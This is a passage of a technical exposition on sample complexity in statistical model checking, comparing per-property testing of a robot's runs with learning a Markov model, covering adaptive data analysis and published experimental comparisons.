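Some infinite families of questions need only slightly more samples than one property. Suppose the owner has three basic objectives: the robot should reach the front door, keep its battery from running out and stay out of the lift. Each customer weights them differently, and the engineer doesn't know the weights while she explores. The best controller for a mixed weighting can differ from the best controller for each objective, so solving the three objectives separately is not enough.

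Wu, Braverman and Yang (2020), in *Accommodating Picky Customers*, prove that for d basic objectives and all possible weightings,

min(d, S) · H³ · S · A / ε²

runs are enough, up to logarithms and for small enough ε. They also prove a lower bound that is smaller only by a factor of H. For three objectives, the engineer therefore pays about three times the cost of one property, compared with 20 times for every property.

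The factor d comes from rounding the weights. Two almost equal weightings give every controller almost the same score, so the engineer only has to cover a grid of weightings. With three weights in steps of 0.01, the grid has at most about a million points. Each additional objective multiplies the number of points by about 100, so the logarithm of that number grows in proportion to d. Once d exceeds S, learning every event in each row takes fewer samples, and the factor stops growing.

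If the objectives are temporal properties, the computation has to track all their monitors together. Three monitors with 4 states each turn the robot's 20 states into 1,280. That increases the computing time, but the table still has only 80 unknown rows. The guarantee covers only weighted combinations of the basic properties, so if the owner later asks about dead ends, the engineer has to count that as a fourth objective.

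### When the outcome is known only through noisy labels

For all the properties so far, a program can tell from a finished run whether the property holds. But if the owner wants to know which controller annoys the building's tenants least, a program can't tell. A rater can watch the recordings and label each move as annoying or not, but two raters may disagree, and the same rater may label a move differently on another day.

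Zhang and colleagues study this situation. For each of N tasks, the engineer has the same stored runs, with one random label for every recorded move. They prove that any method then needs at least about

log N · H² · S · A / ε²

runs. In their example, the engineer already knows the transitions, and every action leads to each state with the same probability. She only has to find the best action in each state from labels that behave like slightly biased coins.

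Suppose one action is annoying 50% of the time and another 60%, and she has 1,000 labels for each. The probability that the labels favor the wrong action is about 3 in a million. That is negligible for one task, but among a billion tasks with independent labels, about 3,000 would go wrong. To get all N tasks right, she has to reduce the chance of a mistake on each task in proportion to 1/N, and the number of labels this takes per action grows with log N.

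No finite set of runs is enough for an unlimited number of such tasks, even if the engineer knows the table perfectly, because the noisy labels for each task add 80 unknown averages, one for each state and action. With exact properties, the unknowns are the same 80 rows however many questions the owner asks. The number of runs needed with noisy labels grows slowly, though, since going from 1,000 tasks to a million only doubles log N.

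This lower bound does not carry over to exact properties, and Zhang and colleagues leave open whether the number of samples must grow with N for those. They also claim an upper bound of log N·H⁵·S·A/ε² for both cases, but Wu and colleagues found a mistake in the proof, which applies a concentration inequality to controllers that depend on the same data. The obvious repair adds a factor of S, which would remove the advantage of a short list over a guarantee for every property. Li and colleagues still list the original bound, as do Ridel and Cohen. For exact properties, Wu and colleagues obtain log N·H⁴·S·A/ε² by a different proof, so the advantage of sharing exploration doesn't depend on the faulty proof.

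The lower bound assumes one label per recorded move. If the noise comes from the raters, the engineer can have more of them label the same recordings and average the labels, which takes no new runs. More raters don't help if the outcome itself varies, for instance because some tenants mind the robot and others don't. She then needs more runs, or has to record who was there and include that in the state.

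## Properties that have not been specified yet

An engineer rarely knows every property she will have to check. A regulator may publish a new rule, or an accident may draw attention to something nobody had considered. The engineer can check such new properties with a learned model, but she can also check many of them with stored runs. How far an incomplete list of properties favors the model depends on whether someone used the data to choose the new properties, whether they concern the same controller, start state and number of moves, and whether anyone recorded the quantities they mention.

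### New properties from people who have not seen the data

Suppose the engineer has stored 41,471 runs, and a regulator who has never seen her results sends her a new property every month. She can't divide δ by N, because she doesn't know N. But she can give each new property a smaller share of δ than the last. The i-th property gets

δᵢ = 6δ / (π²i²).

Since 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6, the shares never add up to more than δ, however many properties arrive. Putting δᵢ into Hoeffding's formula and solving for the error gives

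εᵢ = √( ln(π²i²/(3δ)) / (2n) ).

For δ = 0.05 this gives:

| Property | Error with 41,471 runs | Runs for an error of 0.01 | The same, if N is known and this is the last property |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.0071 | 20,933 | 18,445 |
| 100th | 0.0127 | 66,985 | 41,471 |
| 10,000th | 0.0165 | 113,037 | 64,497 |

She therefore needs less than twice as many runs as she would if she knew N. She can reduce the extra runs by dividing δ among groups that double in size (the first property, the next two, the next four and so on) and splitting each group's share equally among its properties. The 10,000th property then takes about 92,400 runs. She can also reserve a larger share of δ for the properties she expects to matter most, as long as she fixes the shares before she looks at any results.

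Even 113,037 runs take only 1.13 million moves, while learning the model with a uniform guarantee takes 78 million. Properties specified later are therefore no reason to learn the model, as long as the person who specifies them has not seen the data. A regulator who reads the engineer's test report and asks about something odd in it does not meet this condition.

### Properties chosen after looking at the data

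Every recorded run satisfies the property "this run is one of the 41,471 recorded runs", so counting gives it a probability of 1. If the robot could move from every state to every other with equal probability, there would be about 10 trillion equally likely runs, and the true probability would be about 4 in a billion. If each state had only three equally likely next states, there would be 59,049 possible runs. The recorded runs would cover about half of them, so the estimate would still be too high by about 0.5.

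Hoeffding's inequality limits the error for a property fixed before the runs exist. It does not apply here because this property was different for every possible set of runs.

Nobody would ask for the probability of that property, but an engineer can make the same mistake without seeing any of the runs. Suppose she defines 41 random properties, tossing a coin for each of the 10 trillion runs to decide whether it has the property. Each property has a true probability of almost exactly 1/2, and the share of recorded runs that have it is slightly above or below 1/2. She then defines one more property, which a run satisfies if it agrees with the majority of recorded runs on at least 21 of the 41. A new run satisfies it half the time, but a recorded run does so about 51% of the time, because it was included in the counts that determined each majority. The answers for 41 random properties are therefore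 enough to produce an error of 0.01, although the same 41,471 runs would guarantee that accuracy for 100 properties fixed in advance. The error is 0.05 after about 1,000 random properties and 0.29 after 41,471.

Bassily, Nissim and colleagues (2015) give the general rule in *Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis*: with n runs, a number of random properties proportional to ε²n is enough to find one whose count is off by ε. Plain counting therefore needs a number of runs proportional to N/ε², instead of ln N/ε², if the N properties are chosen adaptively. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2014) point out in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* that a single round of looking at answers and then choosing a property is enough to cause this error.

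Tuning an alarm resembles the coin-toss example. Suppose the engineer tries hundreds of warning signs for a dying battery, keeps those that worked on the recorded runs and combines them. She has then chosen the property "the battery dies without an alarm" because its count was low on those same runs. Something similar happens in data analysis competitions, where contestants repeatedly see their scores on one test set while improving their entries. Dwork and colleagues report that in Kaggle competitions, comparing these scores with scores on an unused test set frequently reveals significant overfitting.

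### New runs, hidden runs and noise

The safest remedy is to record new runs for every property chosen this way, which takes 4.15 million runs for 100 properties. If the engineer chooses the properties in rounds, she needs new runs only once per round, so ten rounds of ten properties take 414,710 runs. When a program makes the choices, it may be possible to find an upper bound on the number of rounds from its code. *Program Analysis for Adaptive Data Analysis* (2026) develops an automatic analysis that computes this bound before the program starts.

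She can also keep a second set of runs that she never looks at. She computes each answer from her working set, and a program compares it with the frequency in the hidden set. The program reports only whether the two agree to within 2ε/3. As long as it reports agreement, her choices would have been the same whatever the hidden set contained, so Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound apply to the hidden set as if she had fixed the properties in advance. If the hidden frequencies are all within ε/3 of the truth, every answer that passes is within ε of the truth.

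For 100 properties at ε = 0.01, this takes two sets of 404,424 runs. With probability at least 95%, every answer that passes the comparison is then correct to within 0.01, and no property the analyst chose without looking at the data fails. The first failure reveals information about the hidden runs, so she has to replace them. She needs new runs only when she has chosen a property after looking at the data and its estimate is misleading.

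*The Everlasting Database* (Woodworth, Feldman and colleagues, 2018) turns this idea into a service for many users and an unlimited number of questions. Whenever a comparison fails, the database buys new sets three times as large, halves the failure chance it allows for the next round, and charges the user whose question caused the failure. With high probability, a user who asks M questions without looking at earlier answers pays for at most (96/ε²)·(1 + ln M) samples. At ε = 0.01, this limit is 5.4 million samples for 100 questions, which is more than fresh runs would take, and 7.6 million for 1,000 questions, compared with 53 million for fresh runs.

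Their database also adds random noise to each answer, so adaptive choices cause failures less often. Dwork and colleagues introduced this use of noise with tools from differential privacy, a theory of how to protect the individuals in a data set. A procedure is differentially private with parameter η if replacing one run changes the probability of any set of answers by a factor of at most e^η. (The most widely used version also allows a tiny extra probability.) An engineer who sees only such answers would choose each property with almost the same probability if any one recorded run were replaced by a new one. So a recorded run satisfies the chosen property at most e^η times as often as a new run does. With η = 0.01, the average count is within about 1% of the true value.

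The number of runs follows from two requirements. To protect k answers with a total parameter of η, the noise in each must be about √k/(nη). For an error of ε, η can be at most about ε, and so can the noise. Together these give

n ≈ √k / ε²,

up to constants and logarithms. Dwork and colleagues had √k/ε^2.5, and Bassily and colleagues improved it to this. For large k it is far less than the k/ε² runs that plain counting needs.

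The constants cancel this advantage for any realistic list of properties. The proof by Woodworth and colleagues requires about 2 billion runs in each of the two sets to ensure that 100 adaptive choices at ε = 0.01 don't trigger a failed comparison. With these constants, adding noise takes fewer runs than using fresh data only above roughly 24 million properties. Woodworth and colleagues call their constants pessimistic, but a tighter analysis would have to reduce the required runs by a factor of about 1,000 to match fresh data at 100 properties.

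### How much adaptive choice must cost

Hardt and Ullman, in *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard* (2014), and Steinke and Ullman, in *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery* (2014), proved that some growth with √k is unavoidable. As Bassily and colleagues state the result, any method needs at least about

min(√k, √ln|X|) / ε

samples, where |X| is the number of possible samples, here possible runs. The attack behind it uses fingerprinting codes, which cryptographers devised to trace illegal copies of digital data. The analyst's questions gradually reveal which runs are in the data, and she then asks about a property that fits those runs too well.

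This left a gap of a factor of 1/ε between the lower bound and the √k/ε² of the noise method. Lyu and Talwar (2024) recount in *Fingerprinting Codes Meet Geometry* that a matching lower bound of √k/ε² already existed, but only for methods whose answers are close to both the true probabilities and the frequencies in the recorded runs. A method whose answers only had to be close to the true probabilities might therefore beat that bound.

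Gribelyuk, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Data Analysis and Adversarial Robustness on Insertion-Deletion Streams*, do exactly this and need only

√k/ε + 1/ε²

samples, up to logarithms. Their method gives the recorded runs unequal weights and answers with the weighted frequency. When a second block of runs shows that an answer is off, the method shifts weight toward or away from the runs that satisfy the property. The proof shows that some nearly equal weighting answers all the questions correctly. Each correction brings the weights closer to it by a minimum amount, so there can't be many corrections. A third block checks the second, and so on, with fewer corrections at each level.

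The two terms are equal at k = 1/ε², which is 10,000 properties for ε = 0.01. Up to that point, adaptively chosen properties require no more runs than a single property, apart from logarithmic factors, but those factors are large. The method needs a number of blocks p that grows with log(1/ε), and neighboring blocks must agree to within ε/(4p). With p = 7, that tolerance is 0.00036, and 1 divided by its square is 7.8 million, nearly twice the number of fresh runs that 100 properties require. The result establishes how the number of runs grows, but it is not yet useful to an engineer with 100 properties.

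She might consider rounding her answers instead of adding noise. In *Is Randomness Necessary for Adaptive Data Analysis?*, Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues (2026) prove that against an opponent with unlimited computing power, every method without randomness can fail after about n·log n questions, whereas methods with noise withstand about n². The opponent simulates the method on every data set still possible and picks a question whose answer rules out a constant fraction of them. No real engineer could do this computation. The paper also shows that against opponents with limited computing power, a method can draw its apparent noise from the data, if secure pseudorandom generators exist.

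When the set of possible runs is known and finite, the number of samples does not have to grow with √k. For 20¹⁰ runs, ln|X| is only about 30. The standard method, private multiplicative weights, keeps an estimated probability for every possible run, uses these estimates to compute answers, and corrects them when the data contradict an answer. It is a kind of learned model, but it does not assume the Markov property, so it has to store about 10 trillion numbers, compared with 400 in the table.

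*Efficient Adaptive Data Analysis over Dense Data Distributions* (Huh, 2026) gives a method that avoids the huge list when the engineer has a roughly accurate simulator. If no transition is more than 1.2 times as likely in reality as in the simulator, no 10-move run is more than 1.2¹⁰ ≈ 6.2 times as likely. The number of runs needed is then proportional to 6.2 · ln(k/ε)/ε⁴. For 100 properties at ε = 0.01, that is almost 6 billion before constant factors, so the table still needs far fewer runs.

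### Guarantees that allow any choice

A uniform guarantee makes this unnecessary for the properties it covers. With probability at least 1 − δ, none of them has an error above ε, so the engineer can't find one that does by looking at the data. Dwork and colleagues note that it then makes no difference whether she chooses properties adaptively. The learned model has such a guarantee for every property of a 10-move run. For example, to estimate the probability that a run is one of those recorded, she multiplies the model's table entries along each recorded run and adds up the products. The result is close to the true value, whereas the count gives 1.

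The table she fits to her 41,471 stored runs also has a uniform guarantee, though only to within about 0.14 by the H² formula. If she chooses a property freely after looking at the data, this guarantee is better than any she can get from plain counts.

Counting can also give a uniform guarantee, but for a smaller class of formulas. Suppose she decides beforehand to ask only about formulas of at most 20 symbols. The robot's five places, four battery levels, ten digits, the usual operators and a blank fit into an alphabet of 32 symbols, so there are at most 32²⁰ = 2¹⁰⁰ such formulas. By the union bound, 365,018 shared runs are enough to estimate every one of them to within 0.01. The guarantee holds even if she studies the runs before picking a formula from this class. Each symbol added to the maximum length requires about 17,300 more runs.

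The property for which the count failed is not in the class, because its formula would have to list all 41,471 recorded runs. The 41 random properties are excluded for the same reason. The formula for an alarm with hundreds of tuned settings is also too long. But most safety requirements that people write by hand are short, so adaptive choice is a weak argument for the model in those cases.

The following table compares the remedies for 100 properties at ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05.

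| Method | Runs |
|---|---|
| Fixed list, shared runs (no adaptive choice) | 41,471 |
| Any formula of up to 20 symbols, shared runs | 365,018 |
| Ten rounds of ten, new runs for each round | 414,710 |
| Working set and hidden set, until the first failed comparison | 808,848 |
| New runs for each property | 4.15 million |
| Learned model, 3 possible next states | 7.8 million |
| Noise, with the constants of Woodworth and colleagues | 4 billion |

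All the methods that count whole runs assume that the runs are independent. The moves within one long recording depend on each other, so treating them as separate samples would break this assumption. *Tight Bounds for Answering Adaptively Chosen Concentrated Queries* (2025) notes that most work on adaptive choice assumes independent samples and that much less is known about correlated data.

### Another controller, start state or number of moves

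The model's advantage is clearest when the new question is about something the robot did not do in the recorded runs. Counting can still handle a shorter time limit, since a record of a 10-move run includes its first 7 moves. But stored runs are usually useless for a longer limit, another start state or another controller.

The table can answer such questions if its rows are accurate enough. Suppose the engineer learned it with sampling on request, so that the probability of every event in every row is within 0.001 of the truth. Then, from any start state, the error is at most 0.01 for a 10-move run, 0.02 for a 20-move run, and 0.1 for a 100-move run. These limits don't hold if she learned the table from ordinary runs, which leave the rows of rarely visited states inaccurate.

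To also cover new controllers, the engineer needs all 80 rows, which raises the number of moves she must sample for the model from 78 million to 367 million. She has to sample them before she knows whether anyone will change the controller.

Testing each new controller on a new set of runs takes far less at first. For C controllers with 100 properties each, the union bound has to cover 100·C properties, and the tests take

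C · H · ln(200·C/δ) / (2ε²)

moves. This reaches 367 million at 506 controllers. An owner who changes the controller once a month would need 42 years to get there. But a program that searches for a good controller can easily propose 506 candidates. The search chooses each candidate in the light of earlier results, which does no harm on either route: the tests use new runs for every candidate, and the model's guarantee holds for all controllers at once. So automatic search over controllers gives the engineer a much better reason to learn the model than a growing list of properties does.

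### Quantities nobody recorded

If the owner asks how often the motor overheats and nobody recorded its temperature, the frequency can't be estimated from the stored runs or the table. The engineer has to install a sensor and record new data, which takes 18,445 new runs, or 184,450 moves, for a single property.

Extending the model takes many more moves. If temperature has three levels and affects how the robot moves, the table grows from 20 rows to 60, and learning it takes 266 million moves by the H² formula. If the new quantity doesn't affect the next move, the old rows stay valid. For example, the robot's noise may depend only on its present state, in which case she only has to measure how often the robot is too loud in each of the 20 states. But errors in these measurements also add up over 10 moves, so a similar bound gives 67 million moves, even if the old rows are exact.

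Separate tests therefore have the advantage when a new property depends on a quantity that nobody anticipated. The easiest precaution is to record more quantities than the current properties require. If temperature is logged before anyone needs it, for example, a later property about overheating can be checked on the stored runs like any other new property.

### Renting tests or buying the model

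When each new question needs new runs, the engineer has to choose between testing further and learning the model, without knowing how many questions will come. This is an instance of the ski-rental problem, a standard example in the theory of decisions without knowledge of the future. A skier can rent skis every day or buy them once, but doesn't know how many days she will ski. She should rent until she has spent the purchase price, then buy.

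Let B be the number of moves needed to learn the model. Suppose the engineer tests properties separately until the next test would bring the total above B moves, and then learns the model instead. If the questions stop before that point, she has used only tests, as someone who knew all the questions in advance would have done. Otherwise she uses at most B moves on tests and B on the model, while someone who knew the questions would have used B. She therefore never uses more than twice the fewest possible moves. No fixed rule can guarantee much less than twice the minimum if each test takes few moves compared with B. If a rule learns the model after x moves of testing and the questions then stop, the engineer has used x + B moves. Either testing only or learning the model at the start would have used about the smaller of x and B, and x + B is at least twice that.

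For the robot with a fixed controller, B is 78 million moves. If each property gets fresh runs and the shrinking share of δ from the start of this section, she can test 130 properties before the total exceeds B. If she has saved those runs, she should fit the table to them instead of starting a new collection, because they all start at the depot under the same controller, whatever property she recorded them for. After 130 properties, she has almost all the data the model requires.

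The rule is more useful for new controllers, because runs under old controllers may lack the states and actions that the model needs. With 100 properties per controller and B = 367 million moves, the engineer tests the first 391 controllers and learns the 80-row table when the next one arrives. In the worst case, she uses 733 million moves.

The factor of 2 depends on several assumptions:

- She knows the price of the model in advance. If the worst-case formula overstates it, she keeps testing for too long.
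- The model answers every later question without new data. A quantity nobody recorded breaks this assumption, and so does a change to the robot, such as new wheels.
- Someone who knew the future would pay the same price for each test. In fact she would also know N and could divide δ evenly, which makes her tests cheaper. If the questions stop right after the 392nd controller, she needs only 280 million moves, and the engineer has paid 2.6 times as much.
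- The tests and the model together may fail with probability 2δ. To keep the total at 5%, the engineer has to give each half of it, which adds less than 10% to the number of moves.

The rule also doesn't use anything she knows about the future. If she is about to search over thousands of controllers, she should learn the model at once. If the owner plans to replace the robot next year, she should probably never learn it. And properties that can be tested on stored runs require almost no further sampling. With the shrinking shares of δ, testing on shared runs would take as much sampling as learning the 20-row model only after about 10³³⁷ properties.

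## What measured comparisons found

The crossovers so far come from formulas. Mao and colleagues (2016), Wang and colleagues (2016) and Bazille and colleagues (2020) each tried both approaches on the same systems. None of them varied the number of properties, so readers have to infer a crossover from the results. Most of the systems were computer models with known probabilities, so the researchers could measure each approach's error.

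### Slot machines

Mao and colleagues' first test system is a slot machine with three reels. In each round the player spins one reel, which shows a bar or an apple. The chance of a bar is 70% in the first round and falls in later rounds. Three bars at the end pay 10 and two bars pay 2. Instead of spinning, the player can press a stop button, which ends the game with probability 1/2 and otherwise gives two extra rounds. The 3-round version has 103 states, and the 5-round version has 161.

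The controller is open because the player chooses among four actions. A program played at random, and the researchers used its games to estimate the highest probability of satisfying each of 61 LTL properties under any strategy. They measured the amount of data in symbols, each of which is one display of the machine.

To count directly, they arranged the games in a tree with a separate branch for every history, turned the counts into frequencies and calculated the highest probabilities from the tree. To learn a model, they merged nodes of the same tree whose futures looked alike, so both methods used the same games. Learning was harder here than for the robot's owner, because the display doesn't show how many rounds are left and the program had to infer the states.

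The worst mistake by their measure is estimating a probability as exactly 0 or 1 when it is neither. The table shows how many of the 61 properties had such an estimate.

| Symbols | 3 rounds, counting | 3 rounds, model | 5 rounds, counting | 5 rounds, model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 12 | 4 | 14 | 8 |
| 40,000 | 9 | 0 | 11 | 0 |
| 80,000 | 7 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 160,000 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| 320,000 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
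| 640,000 | 2 | 0 | – | – |
| 1 million | 2 | 0 | – | – |

Counting did worst on six properties whose true probabilities lie between 0.002 and 0.03. Random play makes such outcomes even rarer. If an outcome requires four particular actions in a row and then occurs with probability 0.002, it appears about once in 128,000 random games. The model can still give it a positive probability because it combines moves from different games.

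The model's estimates for these six properties were rough, but better than an estimate of 0. Mao and colleagues measured the error as the relative entropy between the true and estimated probabilities, and found values from 0.001 to 0.01. For example, estimating 6% when the true probability is 3% gives a relative entropy of about 0.01.

Merging also caused the opposite mistake. One property of the 5-round machine has a maximum probability of exactly 1. Counting got this right, but the learned models put it between 0.95 and 0.99 even with a lot of data. The models also gave probabilities of 0.001 to 0.01 to several outcomes that are impossible on the 3-round machine. An engineer could not use these estimates to show that an outcome is impossible, though the tree's estimate of 0 would not prove it either.

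With 1 million symbols from the 3-round machine, the average relative entropy was 0.012 for counting and 0.0048 for the best learned model. For a probability near 1/2, these values correspond to errors of about 0.08 and 0.05. The comparison slightly favors counting, because its average leaves out two properties whose probabilities it wrongly estimated as 0 or 1, which makes their relative entropy infinite. Relative entropy grows roughly with the square of the error, so if the error falls as one over the square root of the number of games, as is usual, counting would need about 2.5 times as many games to match the best model.

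But the advantage depended on how readily the program merged nodes. Models with 133, 161 and 706 states had average errors between 0.0048 and 0.0062. A model with 80 states, fewer than the true 103, had an error of 0.013, slightly worse than counting. When the true number of states is unknown, a model that is somewhat too large is therefore a better choice than one that is too small.

Both routes failed on a group of properties about long games. On the 5-round machine, the true maximum probability that a game lasts at least 9 steps is 0.5, but both routes estimated it at above 0.9, with 40,000 symbols and with 320,000. The tree probably fails because eight choices among four actions give 65,536 action sequences, so most long histories occur only once. The tree assigns probability 1 to whatever came next in such a history, and taking the maximum then selects the histories in which the game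 continued. This is the same error as choosing a property after looking at the data. The model probably fails because the program merges states with different numbers of rounds left, which lets a player in the model continue for too long.

Mao and colleagues conclude that no method was clearly more accurate. Their design suited counting because every recorded game ran to its end, so each property could be decided in every game. The games were also short, at most about 8 moves on average. Random play matches a given strategy on five actions about once in 1,000 games, compared with once in a million for the robot's ten moves. Longer games would have given the model a larger advantage if the program had found the right states.

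The crossovers calculated for an open controller don't apply directly to this experiment, because they were calculated for two routes that both combine moves from different runs in a table, whereas the tree keeps every history separate. The result is closer to the earlier comparison between a table and direct counts from the same stored runs, and it confirms that the table can be more accurate without any new data.

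### Seconds against hours

Checking all 61 properties took a few seconds on a learned model and several hours on the largest trees. Mao and colleagues warn that this is not a fair comparison of speed, because they used PRISM for both, and PRISM works best on models written as a set of modules. A tree of raw data is a plain list of states, and PRISM could handle only about 60,000 of them, although it can check well-structured models with tens of millions.

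A program written for this task would probably also take seconds on the tree. For a simple property, the backward computation needs to visit each node only once. The tree for 1 million symbols has 47,564 nodes, so 61 such properties take about 3 million visits.

They still conclude that learning takes less time when there are many properties. Even a fast counting program has to read all the data once, which takes about as long as building the tree, and merging the nodes takes about as long again. Learning the model therefore takes roughly as long as one round of counting, and each further property adds very little time.

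That argument depends on the counting program rereading the data for every property. If the program checks all the properties in a single pass, much of the advantage disappears. The saving is also only in computing time, because both routes used the same games.

### Random formulas about a computer cluster

Mao and colleagues' second test system is a computer cluster in two halves, each with its own switch and joined by a backbone. Workstations, switches and the backbone fail and return to service at random times. On average, a workstation runs for 2 hours before failing and the backbone runs for 10. There is no controller to choose. Time is continuous, so the model also includes the rate at which the system leaves each state.

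The researchers generated random formulas with time limits of up to 20 hours and removed those that couldn't distinguish the true system from the learned model and a crude baseline. More than 600 formulas remained for each cluster size. The table gives the average absolute error with 40,000 symbols from about 400 runs, averaged over eight data sets.

| Workstations in each half | States | Formulas | Learned model | Tree of raw data |
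|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 200 | 677 | 0.015 | 0.037 |
| 8 | 648 | 637 | 0.014 | 0.045 |
| 10 | 968 | 635 | 0.053 | 0.164 |

The model's errors are about a third of the tree's, a larger advantage than on the slot machines, and one model was used to answer hundreds of questions that nobody had in mind when it was built. However, the small number of runs can't fully explain the tree's errors. With 400 complete runs, the average error should be at most about 0.02 for any property, even one with probability 1/2, and the tree's was much larger. The comparison is therefore weaker evidence for learning than it appears.

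The most likely cause is that many runs ended before the formulas' time limits. The tree then contains no information about the remaining hours, whereas the model can continue from any state it has seen. Mao and colleagues found that the tree became inaccurate as the time limit grew for the two properties they studied in detail. The tree also has to estimate a separate exit rate for each history, often from a single observation.

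The experiment shows that a model is valuable when the recordings are too short to answer the questions directly, but not that it would beat counts from 400 runs of sufficient length. The model's error of about 0.015 on the two smaller clusters is close to what such counts would achieve, and its error of 0.053 on the largest cluster is clearly worse.

### One failure property or all of CTL

Bazille and colleagues most directly measured the ratio that determines the crossover. On five small systems, they counted how many moves they had to observe to estimate one property, and how many to learn a model that is accurate, according to their theorem, for all CTL properties. The single property was that the system fails before returning to its start state. They set ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05 and repeated each measurement 100 times, except that they learned the full model of the 64-state system only once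 because it took so long.

The next table lists the moves they measured. The crossovers are calculated from the ratio r between the two numbers, assuming every property takes as many moves as the failure property at the same failure chance. For fresh runs, the crossover is the N at which N · ln(2N/δ) reaches r · ln(2/δ). For shared runs, it is the N at which ln(2N/δ) reaches r · ln(2/δ).

| System | Moves, one property | Moves, all CTL properties | Ratio | Crossover, fresh runs | Crossover, shared runs |
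|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 states, first system | 191 | 1,463 | 7.7 | 6 | 47 billion |
| 3 states, second system | 991 | 4,159 | 4.2 | 4 | 130,000 |
| 30 states | 2,753 | 8,404 | 3.1 | 3 | 1,900 |
| 64 states, some very rare | 1,386 | 1,872,863 | 1,351 | about 500 | 10²¹⁶³ |
| 200 states | 18,335 | 79,823 | 4.4 | 4 | 240,000 |

Bazille and colleagues write that the full model took 4.3 to 7 times as many moves as the single property, excluding the system with rare states, but their measurements range from 3.1 to 7.7 times.

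Except on the 64-state system, these crossovers for fresh runs are far below the 176 properties calculated for the robot. The length of the runs partly explains the difference. In the systems with 30 and 200 states, every state leads to every other with equal probability, so a run takes on average 15 and 100 moves, respectively, to fail or return. By Hoeffding's formula, this accuracy requires 185 runs, or about 2,800 and 18,500 moves, which almost exactly matches the measurements. A test with such long runs visits every state many times, so it collects much of the data needed for a model.

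The robot's runs are also fairly long for its number of states, with 10 moves and 20 states. Its higher crossover comes almost entirely from the factor of H², which accounts for errors that build up along a run. Without build-up, the formula would put the robot's crossover at 4 properties. The measurements don't include this factor because the refined conditioning used in the experiments treats these systems as if errors didn't build up.

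That refinement is not valid for every CTL property, and without it the full model takes at least 400 times as many moves. The crossovers for fresh runs then rise from 3–6 to about 460–1,060, excluding the 64-state system. Correcting the faulty step from single to summed errors raises the requirement for the larger systems further. The low crossovers therefore show how the published algorithm performs, but an engineer who needs the full guarantee can't rely on them.

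Bazille and colleagues also checked how often the learned probability of failure was within 0.1 of the true value. In 1,000 repetitions on each of the two smallest systems, it was within that margin 999 and 995 times, and the guarantee requires only 950. Because they checked only the failure property, the result doesn't show how often all CTL properties were within 0.1 at the same time, which is the claim that distinguishes the full model from a test.

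For the systems with 3 states, counting over shared runs may take fewer moves than learning for the whole language. Three states allow at most 27 different "until" properties. By the union bound, testing all of them takes 1.9 times as many runs as testing one, compared with the measured ratios of 7.7 and 4.2 for learning. But the runs would have to be longer, because each one has to continue until it has decided every property.

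### Rare states and very large systems

The 64-state system describes nine components that fail and return to service. The state in which all nine have failed is extremely rare. An engineer can estimate how likely the system is to reach this state before returning to its start without ever observing it, since its absence from the data already shows that the probability is small. But CTL formulas can also cover what happens after all nine components have failed, so the algorithm needed enough observed moves from that state as well. This is why learning the full model took 1,351 times as many moves as estimating the probability of the single property.

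The robot's calculation avoided this sampling requirement only because its properties cover 10 moves from the depot. Bazille and colleagues suggest restricting the guarantee to formulas about events that matter. That would reduce the fixed number of samples the model needs, but someone would have to decide in advance which events matter.

The algorithm for learning a full model has to visit every state a number of times, so it could not handle systems with hundreds of thousands of states or more. For those systems, the comparison used a model that is accurate for a single property and covers only the states that the runs visit. Examples include three versions of a protocol called Herman, with between 129 million and 10 billion states. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.001, 506 runs were enough.

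Massart's formula gives about 506 runs for any property with a probability of 0 or 1 at this accuracy, so the low number has little to do with learning. On egl, a protocol for signing contracts, the property has a probability of 1/2, and the number rises to about 38,000, the same as Hoeffding's formula gives. In both cases, direct counting with the same formula would take as many runs. As with the robot's 1,000 trips, the guarantee covers only that one property, so these results imply no crossover.

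The comparison method in this experiment only tested whether a probability was above a threshold, so it needed fewer runs, 219 for Herman and about 1,000 for egl. On some systems it ran out of time or memory while analyzing which states were still reachable.

### Equal computing time

Wang and colleagues tested whether learning a model gives better answers than counting when both have the same computing time. They used six benchmark systems that come with PRISM and randomly generated Markov chains, and allowed between 30 seconds and 30 minutes. They measured error as a percentage of the true probability.

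Wang and colleagues tested two ways of learning a model. The first merges nodes of a tree, as the program of Mao and colleagues does. It chooses how much to merge using a score that rewards a good fit and penalizes a large model, and it relies on this score having a single peak. Wang and colleagues found that on several systems the score rises and falls repeatedly, so the search can settle on a poor model. The second method, their own, generates many candidate models, keeps those with the best scores and recombines them, as in natural selection. Given the same time, it was usually more accurate than the first.

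Counting was significantly more accurate than both learned models. The learned models were accurate when the true system was small, such as a random chain with 8 states, but sometimes far off when it was larger. On some systems the error went up and down as the learner got more data, so an engineer who doesn't know the true answer can't tell when she has collected enough.

Merging distorted the answers for one of the systems, a protocol for electing a leader. The true probability that the computers elect a leader within L rounds rises in jumps as L increases. In the learned models it rises smoothly, so their answers for L = 3, 4 and 5 were significantly wrong, while counting reproduced the jumps. On another protocol, the properties were so unlikely that no recorded run satisfied them, so learning returned 0, and counting doesn't help in that case either.

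These results agree with the calculations, which favor counting for a single property. They don't cover long lists of properties, because each method had the full time for each answer. If counting uses fresh runs for every property, each of N properties gets 1/N of the time, and counting's errors grow by a factor of √N. The model's errors stay about the same, since checking more properties on it takes little time. If counting is 10 times as accurate as the model for one property, the two methods would be equally accurate at about 100 properties.

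With shared runs, the counting program keeps its advantage for much longer lists. The experiment also measures computing time instead of samples. Simulated runs of a protocol are fast, so the counting program can count many of them while the learner is still merging nodes. On a physical robot, the runs take up almost all the time, so a slow learning program matters much less.

Wang and colleagues also studied two systems for which they considered counting impractical, because they had one long recording of each and couldn't restart them many times. The first was a set of simulated gene networks with up to 1,024 states. Wang and colleagues call the learned models reasonably precise, because the mean squared error of the long-run state probabilities was tiny, 0.47 × 10⁻⁷ for the largest network. But the typical error for that network was 0.0002, about 20% of the average state probability of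 about 0.001. For the 32-state network, the typical error was only about 2% of the average probability.

The other system was a real water treatment plant with about 50 sensors. Models of three of these sensors gave the next reading an average probability of 0.97 or more on data from another day. But the readings change slowly, so always predicting no change might do almost as well. The results show that learning from a single recording is possible. Nobody checked a safety property on these models, so the results don't show how accurately they would answer safety questions.

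## Methods between one test per property and a full model

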